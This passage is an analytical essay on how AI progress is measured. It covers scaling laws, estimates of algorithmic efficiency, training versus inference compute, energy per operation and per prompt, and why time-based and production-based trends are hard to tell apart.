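Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both fell short, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method but did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. This is one task based on one paper, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and attributes the more impressive results elsewhere to narrow tasks where success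 is easy to verify.

One can record which parts of a researcher's job AI systems can do, instead of counting the systems as researchers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are judgments, and Epoch AI calls the list a first version. Still, the ratings could show a growing share of automated work without treating a million tokens as a fixed amount of research.

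How to count AI researchers matters most if they eventually do all the work. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With that λ, doubling the number of researchers would speed up discovery 2.6-fold. Bloom and colleagues used a λ of 1 as their main assumption and 0.75 as a check. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, and nothing else holds them back, each doubling of quality would take 76% as long as the previous one. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

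With computation fixed and an ε of two-thirds, the same λ and β imply a slowdown. The second doubling would take about 6.6 months and the third 9.6. To narrow this disagreement, Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computation for experiments, and computation for running AI researchers.

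## Progress per unit of computation

A developer can use extra computation to get a better model, or use a better method to get an equally good model with less computation. Scaling laws describe how much a model improves with extra computation when the method stays the same. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency describe how much computation a better method saves. For language models, these estimates range from 1.6× to 60× a year.

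### What ten times more computation buys

The scaling law that Ho and colleagues started from has separate terms for model size and data. If developers always split a training budget between the two in the best proportion, it simplifies to a formula in training compute, C:

L = E + k / C^γ

E is still the minimum error, k is a constant, and γ is the scaling exponent. (If α and β in the original formula are both 0.3, γ is 0.15.) More computation reduces only the part of the error above E. To halve that part, a developer has to multiply C by 2^(1/γ), so a small difference in γ greatly changes the amount of computation needed.

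*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a γ of 0.093 in small transformers. It also cites a value of 0.154 from a 2022 study, which used different data and split text into tokens differently. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computation, which corresponds to a γ of 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that training compute keeps growing 5× a year and that methods don't improve.

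| γ | Computation for 10% less error above the floor | Computation for half the error above the floor | Years to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.154 | 2.0× | 90× | 2.8 |
| 0.093 | 3.1× | 1,700× | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 8.2× | 1,000,000× | 8.6 |

People call this curve both "steady" and "diminishing" because they read it on different scales. With a γ of 0.093, each tenfold increase in computation removes 19% of the remaining error, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. But the absolute gains shrink. If the error above the floor starts at 1.00, the first tenfold increase removes 0.19, the second 0.16 and the third 0.13, and the third takes a hundred times as much added computation as the first. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord calls the apparent lack of diminishing returns on such charts deceptive. Progress plotted against dates also looks steady, as long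 as budgets keep growing exponentially.

Gwern notes in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns to scale have always diminished in this sense, and that "diminishing returns" really means results worse than the known power law predicts. By that definition, a model that costs ten times as much as its predecessor and lands exactly on the curve does not show diminishing returns.

### Matching AlexNet with fewer FLOP

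The best-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency concerns AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained later designs until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They calculated the computation each design needed by multiplying the FLOP per training image by the number of images. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it used half as many FLOP per pass through the images and 22 times fewer passes. Moore's law would have given a gain of 11× over the same seven years. Hernandez and Brown state the trend as a halving of the required computation every 16 months, and an influential forecast of advanced AI later relied on that rate.

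The 44× estimate depends partly on how long AlexNet was originally trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a model learns, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of two to four. The estimate was too low in other ways, because developers had tuned the newer designs for their best final score, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and a FLOP count excludes gains from simpler number formats and from keeping chips busier.

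Progress on other tasks was faster. On one translation test, the computation needed to match a 2014 model fell 61-fold in three years. OpenAI matched its own program for the video game Dota two months later with a fifth of the computation. Hernandez and Brown don't treat that result as comparable to the progress of a whole field, because it was one team improving its own work.

### From 3× to 60× a year

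Old language models rarely have scores on the same tests as new ones, so Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 models instead of comparing pairs. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months. In the published paper, the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 64× to 1.5× a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000×, but the researchers point out that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data.

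MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its researcher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. At every fifth point on the index, the researcher listed each model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through the list. Averaging the slopes, with more weight on the levels that seemed most reliable, showed the training compute needed to reach a given level falling 57× a year. The median was 16×.

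At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 18 months | Language models, with data and model size fixed |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | 16 months | Image classifiers at AlexNet's level |
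| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 11 months | Language models, rebuilt from separate innovations |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 8 months | Language models, from a fitted formula |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3 months | Language models matching earlier ones |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57× | 2 months | The same |

Surveys tend to give estimates in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 4× a year for the computation in the largest training runs and 6× for algorithms. These multiply to 24×, but the paper uses a deliberately cautious 10× for effective compute.

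These differences matter for any rule that applies to models above a certain amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, warns that such thresholds would have to keep falling and cites rates of progress from 3× to 60× a year. The compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years at the lower rate and in just over one year at the higher.

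### Objections to the 60× estimate

One reader of the MIRI post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced most of the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so any efficient model that later matched them would seem to show very rapid progress. The researcher had already recalculated each slope leaving out one record-setting model at a time, and found that Llama was not the most influential model at its level. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. The critic conceded the point but still thought the drop in the average was large for two models.

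The leave-one-out results are less stable for single levels. At an index score of 30, the slope stays between 14× and 26× a year whichever model is left out. At 40, it ranges from 9× to 17,000×. With every model included, the slopes at different levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The critic regarded this spread as the main reason to distrust the method. The median is therefore a better summary than the 60× in the title.

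The two disagreed less than it first seemed. After allowing for other evidence, the researcher estimated 20× overall, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catching up with existing models, and expected the computation needed to reach one score to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

### Easy levels, hard levels and borrowed knowledge

The choice of level explains some of the range. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the fixed-level method to image classifiers at several levels of accuracy. The computation needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure would mean a gain of roughly 250,000× a year. Only a few recent models reach the hardest levels, and the first to do so has often used far more computation than necessary,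 as with the prices of new models. A recent index adds another bias because it includes skills, such as using software tools, that developers of older models never trained for.

Later developers can also learn from the models they are trying to match. In distillation, a small model trains on the answers of a larger one. If a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 10²⁴ on a small one that learns to do almost as well from its answers, comparing the two shows a hundredfold gain. But training the small model would have taken more computation without the large one. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" left distilled models out of its main estimate. MIRI kept them in because, it argued, developers will use existing models to train new ones.

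MIRI's choice makes sense for predicting how quickly a capability will spread, but it is poor for predicting progress at the frontier, where developers have no better model to learn from. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, accounted for most of the advance at the frontier, while technical progress had its largest effects on models below it.

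Better data can look like a better algorithm even without distillation. Nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from software tuned to particular chips. Only the data and the learning algorithms reduce the number of FLOP. Together they give 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year.

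The same post suggests that some of Amodei's estimate of 4× a year may be double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, so the share of their peak speed it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, they may record a 1.5× improvement in efficiency. But an estimate of the company's computation that assumes a constant 60% of its chips' peak speed already includes that gain.

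Overtraining raises estimates of progress per unit of inference compute and lowers estimates per unit of training compute. Developers often make a model smaller than the best size for its training budget and train it on more data, because a small model is cheaper to run. If α and β are again 0.3, and the two error terms are equal at the best size, a model a quarter of that size would need 11 times as much data to reach the same error. Training it would take 2.8 times as many FLOP, but generating each token would take about a quarter as many. An analyst would therefore find a fourfold improvement when counting inference compute and a decline when counting training compute, although the method hasn't changed.

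### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000× efficiency gain estimated by Ho and colleagues. In small models, all the changes the researchers tested together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. The researchers then added estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the model. This raised the total to 76×, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

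Most of the missing gain comes from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with the size of the training run because the transformer has a larger γ. Setting the two error formulas equal shows how many times more computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C FLOP:

advantage ∝ C^(γ_T/γ_L − 1)

Here γ_T and γ_L are the exponents for the transformer and the LSTM. The researchers use the trend among notable models to put training compute for 2023 at about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers increased training efficiency by a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and it also matters more in larger runs. Innovations that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to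 about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

The measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much computation. The model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. The 63% comes entirely from using an existing invention at larger scale.

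Developers with small budgets have therefore gained much less from new algorithms. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper suggests a gain of perhaps 20× over the decade, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if future progress also benefits large runs most, even a sudden improvement in algorithms, such as one from automated research, might not have its full effect until developers had enough training compute to use it.

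The 352× figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from models of at most 29 million parameters. Researchers have spent far more effort finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time. These formulas fit the data nearly as well as the one they preferred, so the historical record alone can't show how much of the progress depended on scale.

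### Training compute and inference compute

Most of these estimates count only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning, and the resulting reasoning models use more computation per answer. MIRI's count excludes both kinds of computation, although MIRI scores reasoning models at their highest setting.

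In one of its own examples, Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the computation of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model scored higher. But only the newer model reasons at length, and it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens. The saving in training computation was still real, because the two models were about equally capable before the final stages of training.

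In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of reasoning models' improvement comes from reinforcement learning and how much from writing more tokens. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was built on the older one. Claude 3.7's scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens the earlier model used and attributed the difference in scores at that point to reinforcement learning. Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to writing more tokens, up to 30 times as many on the MATH test.

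| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed the gains about equally to training and reasoning. They used Claude 3.7 with its reasoning switched off to show the effect of training alone, but Ord notes that even in this mode the model produced about twice as much text as the earlier model.

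A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares the compute used for reinforcement learning with the compute used for inference in OpenAI's reasoning models. Matching the improvement from 100 times more inference compute typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Such large increases were feasible because developers started from a very low base. Ord expects them to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning, which requires extra compute for every answer, as the main source of further gains from this approach.

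A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic computation axis is not impressive in itself. Suppose a program guesses at random, has a 1% chance of being right each time, and can check its guesses. It solves 10% of problems with 10 guesses, 26% with 30, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Much of that curve looks almost straight when plotted this way. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord says that it is hard to tell the scaling of OpenAI's o1 from brute force on such a chart, but guesses that o1 does better.

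The best reply to Ord is Redwood Research's distinction between doing more work and using more computation for the same work. Ord's tests keep the questions fixed, so the extra tokens do mean more computation for the same work. On agent tasks, the token count may grow only because the tasks are longer. Redwood Research accepts, however, that some 2025 results, such as AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did depend on much more inference compute relative to the cost of human work.

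Ord's decomposition also covers only one step, from one company's ordinary model to its first reasoning model. Ord agrees that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more informative, but outsiders lack the data. One critic adds that developers can use inference compute to improve training. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep the correct answers, and train the next model to reach them in fewer steps. The next model would then retain the gain while using less computation per answer.

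Whether training or inference efficiency is the right measure depends on the question. The two improved at similar rates for image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to run a classifier at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months. For automated research, Tadepalli argues that inference efficiency matters more because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Because there were few direct measurements, Tadepalli combined one estimate of inference efficiency with three of training efficiency to get an estimate of 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×.

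Tadepalli then simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations where efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

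## Progress per joule

A FLOP count leaves out how much electricity each operation uses, and engineers have cut that amount enormously since the first computers. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so a chip's FLOP/s per watt equals its FLOP per joule. Nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat, so one that does more operations per joule needs less electricity and less cooling for the same work.

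### Why clock speeds stalled

When a transistor switches on and off, the transistor and its wires fill with electric charge and empty again. This takes

energy per switch = C × V²

Here C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt, and V is the supply voltage. A chip's power is roughly the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches per second.

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens when manufacturers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. If both fall by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance also falls by about 30%, so the energy per switch, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, falls 2.8-fold. The smaller transistors can also switch 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors at 1.4 times the speed make 2.8 times as many switches per second, so the chip gives off no more heat than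 before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

In more recent generations, according to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, energy per switch only halved. Doubling the number of transistors used up that entire saving, so clock speed had to stay the same to keep power constant.

The obstacle was supply voltage, which fell slowly or not at all from the 130-nanometre generation onwards. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How fast it grows depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. As Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, designers could therefore no longer lower the threshold, and with a fixed threshold a lower supply voltage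 makes the transistor slower. By 2005 Horowitz and colleagues considered power the main problem in chip design.

The industry had never followed Dennard's rules exactly. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, covers 790 processors. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the early 1990s, then lowered it only roughly in proportion to the square root of the transistor's dimensions. Designers also split the work into shorter steps, which raised clock speeds much faster than transistors were improving. Power per square millimetre therefore rose more than 32-fold between 1985, the year of Intel's 386 processor, and 2005. Clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s because chips could not get much hotter, and forecasts that had extrapolated their growth failed.

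Transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers could still make transistors smaller without lowering the voltage. Designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel, which takes less energy than doing it faster. In a calculation by Horowitz and colleagues for a simple circuit, a small gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Two units running at half speed therefore use less energy than one at full speed, if the task can be divided between them. Neural network computations are easy to divide, so AI chips benefited more than most from this shift to parallel work.

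### Koomey's series

In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues published estimates of computations per unit of electricity going back to the vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s. The number had doubled every 1.6 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Koomey had not looked separately at the years after 2000. When he later did, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years, as reported in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. Efficiency grows 76-fold per decade at the first rate and 14-fold at the second. The slowdown had barely affected the original trend line because it covered only nine of the more than sixty years in the fit.

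The early part of the series has the same weakness as Nordhaus's price index, since no single task suits machines from every decade. In *Electrical efficiency of computing*, AI Impacts accepts the trend but says it did not know how the researchers had measured a computation.

These figures describe peak efficiency, which a computer reaches at full load. Most personal computers are idle most of the time. Suppose a laptop draws 30 watts at full load for 1% of the time and 3 watts while idle for the rest. Idling uses 91% of the energy. If its maker cuts the idle power to half a watt, the laptop does the same work with about a quarter of the energy, although its peak efficiency hasn't changed.

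Efficiency in typical use can therefore improve much faster than peak efficiency. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, reported that typical-use efficiency would double about every 1.5 years between 2008 and 2020, while peak efficiency would double every 2.7 years. The figures came from the chip maker AMD, where Koomey's co-author Sam Naffziger worked, and those for the later years were based on plans for future products.

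Peak efficiency is more relevant to AI data centres, which keep their expensive chips busy. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time of leading AI chips' energy efficiency at two years. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule.

### The limits of present chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more energy-efficient the present kind of chip can become. It starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times that much energy to hold a bit reliably. A simple operation on 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 switches, and perhaps 3,000 once the control circuits are included.

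Each switch also charges a length of wire, and in modern chips the wires probably use more energy than the transistors. The capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed since 2007, but designers can still save energy by shortening the wires and lowering the voltage. The researchers assumed the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

The researchers sampled values from these ranges many times. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assumed that an operation on 16-bit numbers takes 16 times as much energy, which puts the limit at about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency grows 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100's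 release in 2022, and the ends of that range after about 11 and 21 years.

The estimate assumes that chips will keep losing the energy used in every switch as heat. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could in principle exceed the estimated limit but are very hard to build. The limit applies to operations per joule, so answers per joule can keep rising after chips stop improving if developers find models that need fewer operations per answer.

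### Answers per joule from 2023 to 2025

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how efficiently AI models answer about a million chat and reasoning questions on local hardware, meaning computers that people can own instead of renting time in a data centre. A model succeeded on a reasoning question if it gave the correct answer, and on a chat question if another AI model judged its reply at least as good as a much larger model's. For each year, they paired what they considered the best local model with the best local chip.

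| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Success rate per kilowatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.79 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18 |

Success per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years. The researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The model factor is just the ratio of the later success rate to the earlier one.

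However, watts measure how fast a chip uses energy, not how much it uses. A chip that draws half as much power as another but takes ten times as long to answer scores twice as well per watt, even though it uses five times as much energy per answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report success per joule, which rose 18-fold. Models again contributed 3.1×, but chips contributed 5.9×, because newer chips also answer faster. Changing the denominator from watts to joules makes hardware the larger source of progress.

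Neither part of the gain is a good guide to the next two years. The success rate on these questions can rise at most another 1.4-fold, to 100%. The gain from chips may cover more than two years of development, since Nvidia's data sheet for the chip that represents 2023 dates from March 2019. The period for the 18-fold gain is also unclear. It would be 8.7× a year over the 16 months given in the chart that shows it, or 4.2× a year over two years.

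The energy measurements cover only the AI chip, or the graphics part of Apple's chip. The chips also answered one question at a time, whereas a chip in a data centre handles many users' questions together. The researchers found that processing 64 questions at once gave 11 to 20 times as much success per joule.

### What a measured prompt includes

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports energy use measured in Google's own data centres. In May 2025, the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02.

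If Google had counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centres, its figure would have been 0.10 watt-hours. Even the full figure leaves out training, data storage, the user's own device and the networks that carry the prompt. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 without explaining what it covered, so the two companies' figures don't show whose service is more efficient. Two independent benchmarks of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, used different methods and differed sixfold in energy per prompt.

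Multiplying Google's median by the number of prompts also doesn't give total energy. If 90 prompts take 0.24 watt-hours each and ten long ones take 10 each, the median is 0.24 but the average is 1.2. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. They ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so the median doesn't reflect differences between prompts to the same model.

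The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Google attributes 23× to changes in its models and 1.4× to keeping machines busier. The researchers did not hold the difficulty of the prompts or the quality of the answers constant, so this is not a fixed-level trend. Moving ordinary prompts to a smaller model also lowers the median, and can save a lot of energy without any new technology. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, sending easy questions to small local models cut total energy by 64%, even when the system choosing the model was right only 80% of the time.

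### Rising efficiency, rising consumption

Training a leading model takes more energy each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed for a training run has been doubling annually. Because runs have also lengthened by about 1.4× a year, the energy per run has grown about 2.8× a year. Dividing the 5× yearly growth in training compute by the 1.4× growth in chip efficiency gives a somewhat higher estimate of 3.6×. The energy used per answer can also rise. If a reasoning model writes 30 times as many tokens to get a better score, as in Ord's comparison of two Claude models, each answer takes more energy unless the energy per token falls 30-fold.

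Total power demand has also grown. By the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in New York State. Yet in July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a single chatbot query used less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds.

The largest data centres show how efficiency and consumption can rise together. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, or 2.3× a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3× a year. In the table, both records start at 100.

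| | Start | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity | 100 | 328 | 1,077 |
| Power capacity | 100 | 230 | 528 |
| Computing per unit of power | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.04 |

Efficiency improves by 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 40% for leading chips. The site still needs more than five times as much power after two years, though without the better chips it would need almost eleven times as much. Power use falls only if efficiency grows faster than the amount of computing.

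Computing capacity may also understate how much useful work the chips can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8× as much agent work as a year earlier.

### When energy is the limit

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. According to Ho and colleagues' figures for 2023, an H100 cost $30,000, and running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000. If the chip were 40% more efficient, the total cost would fall by less than 3%. Lower electricity costs per operation can therefore explain little of the growth in demand, and a developer with plenty of power would mostly choose chips by their price.

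A limit on power can change which chip is the better choice. Suppose chip A costs $10,000 and chip B costs $20,000. Both draw one kilowatt, but B does 1.4 times as much work. With $100 million to spend on chips and no power limit, a company can buy 10,000 of A or 5,000 of B, and A gives it 43% more computing. If the site can supply only five megawatts, the company can run 5,000 of either, and B gives it 40% more. Chip A still does more work per dollar, but the company can power only half of the A chips it could buy.

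Analysts disagree about how often AI companies face such a limit. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. It has also outlined how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. In November 2026, it estimated that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Until a new site is ready, though, a company that has used all the power at its existing sites can do more computing only by using that power more efficiently.

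In China, the supply of chips is a tighter limit than the supply of energy. Energy is abundant, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Phones and laptops face limits on heat and energy, no matter how much their owners can spend. Success per watt matters when the device can't get rid of heat fast enough, and success per joule determines how many questions it can answer before the battery runs out.

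## Why the denominators are hard to tell apart while everything grows exponentially

Spending, chip output, computation and power use in AI have all grown roughly exponentially while capabilities improved, so a trend per year, per dollar or per unit of computation can fit the same history. As long as these inputs keep growing at their old rates, extrapolating from any one of them gives nearly the same forecast. The forecasts diverge only when the growth of one input speeds up or slows down.

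### Sahal's result

Moore's law and Wright's law show the problem in its simplest form. Suppose the cost c of a product falls exponentially with time t, and its cumulative production x grows exponentially:

c = c₀ × e^(−mt)

x = x₀ × e^(gt)

Here m is the rate at which cost falls and g is the rate at which cumulative production grows. The second equation gives t = log(x/x₀) / g. Putting this into the first equation removes time:

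c = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

Wright's law says that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Devendra Sahal first pointed out that the law follows whenever cost falls exponentially over time and cumulative production grows exponentially. The derivation doesn't assume that making more of a product has any effect on its cost.

If cost halves every two years and cumulative production doubles every year, m/g is one half. Each doubling of production then multiplies cost by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, a 29% cut. One analyst can report that cost halves every two years and another that it falls 29% per doubling of production, and no data from this period could prove either wrong. The table shows what each analyst would predict for the following eight years if the growth rate of production changed.

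| Production over the next eight years | Growth in cumulative production | Fall in cost, time-based law | Fall in cost, production-based law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative total doubles every eight months | 4,096× | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| Cumulative total doubles every year, as before | 256× | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| Cumulative total doubles every two years | 16× | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Yearly output stops growing | 5× | 16-fold | 2.2-fold |

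(In the last row, the most recent year accounts for half of everything ever made, so eight more such years add four times the existing total.)

Real industries have mostly stayed close to the second row. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Each technology's measured Wright exponent nearly matched the value of m/g calculated from its cost and production trends, which explains why Moore's law and Wright's law scored almost equally well in the paper's hindcasts. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that included both time and production. It fitted past data well but predicted badly, because the data couldn't reliably separate the effects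 of the two.

### Cheaper products sell more

Production and cost can move together because low prices increase sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model that Nordhaus published in 2014. In that model, cost falls at a rate a for reasons unrelated to production, and also falls with cumulative production according to a true exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d when prices are constant, and buyers purchase ε% more for each 1% fall in price. An analyst who compares only cost and production will then measure an exponent of

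(a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

The measured exponent equals b, the effect of production on cost, only if a, the rate at which cost falls regardless of production, is zero. Suppose instead that b is zero, and that cost and price halve every two years anyway. Buyers purchase 1% more for each 1% fall in price, and demand would have doubled every two years even at constant prices. Production then doubles every year, and the measured exponent is one half. An analyst would find the same 29% cost cut per doubling of production as in the earlier example, even though production had no effect on cost.

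Including both time and cumulative production in a regression does not separate their effects well, because cumulative production grows too smoothly. In one series of contracts for American military aircraft, the monthly growth of production varied by about 4.7 percentage points around its average, while the growth of cumulative production varied by only 0.6. On a logarithmic scale, a total that grows so steadily is almost a straight line in time. Attributing more of the effect to one variable and less to the other then changes the fit very little, so the estimates are unstable.

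AI has a similar loop. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more computation. Computation and capabilities are therefore correlated partly because companies with better models can buy more chips.

### Time horizons as a function of computation

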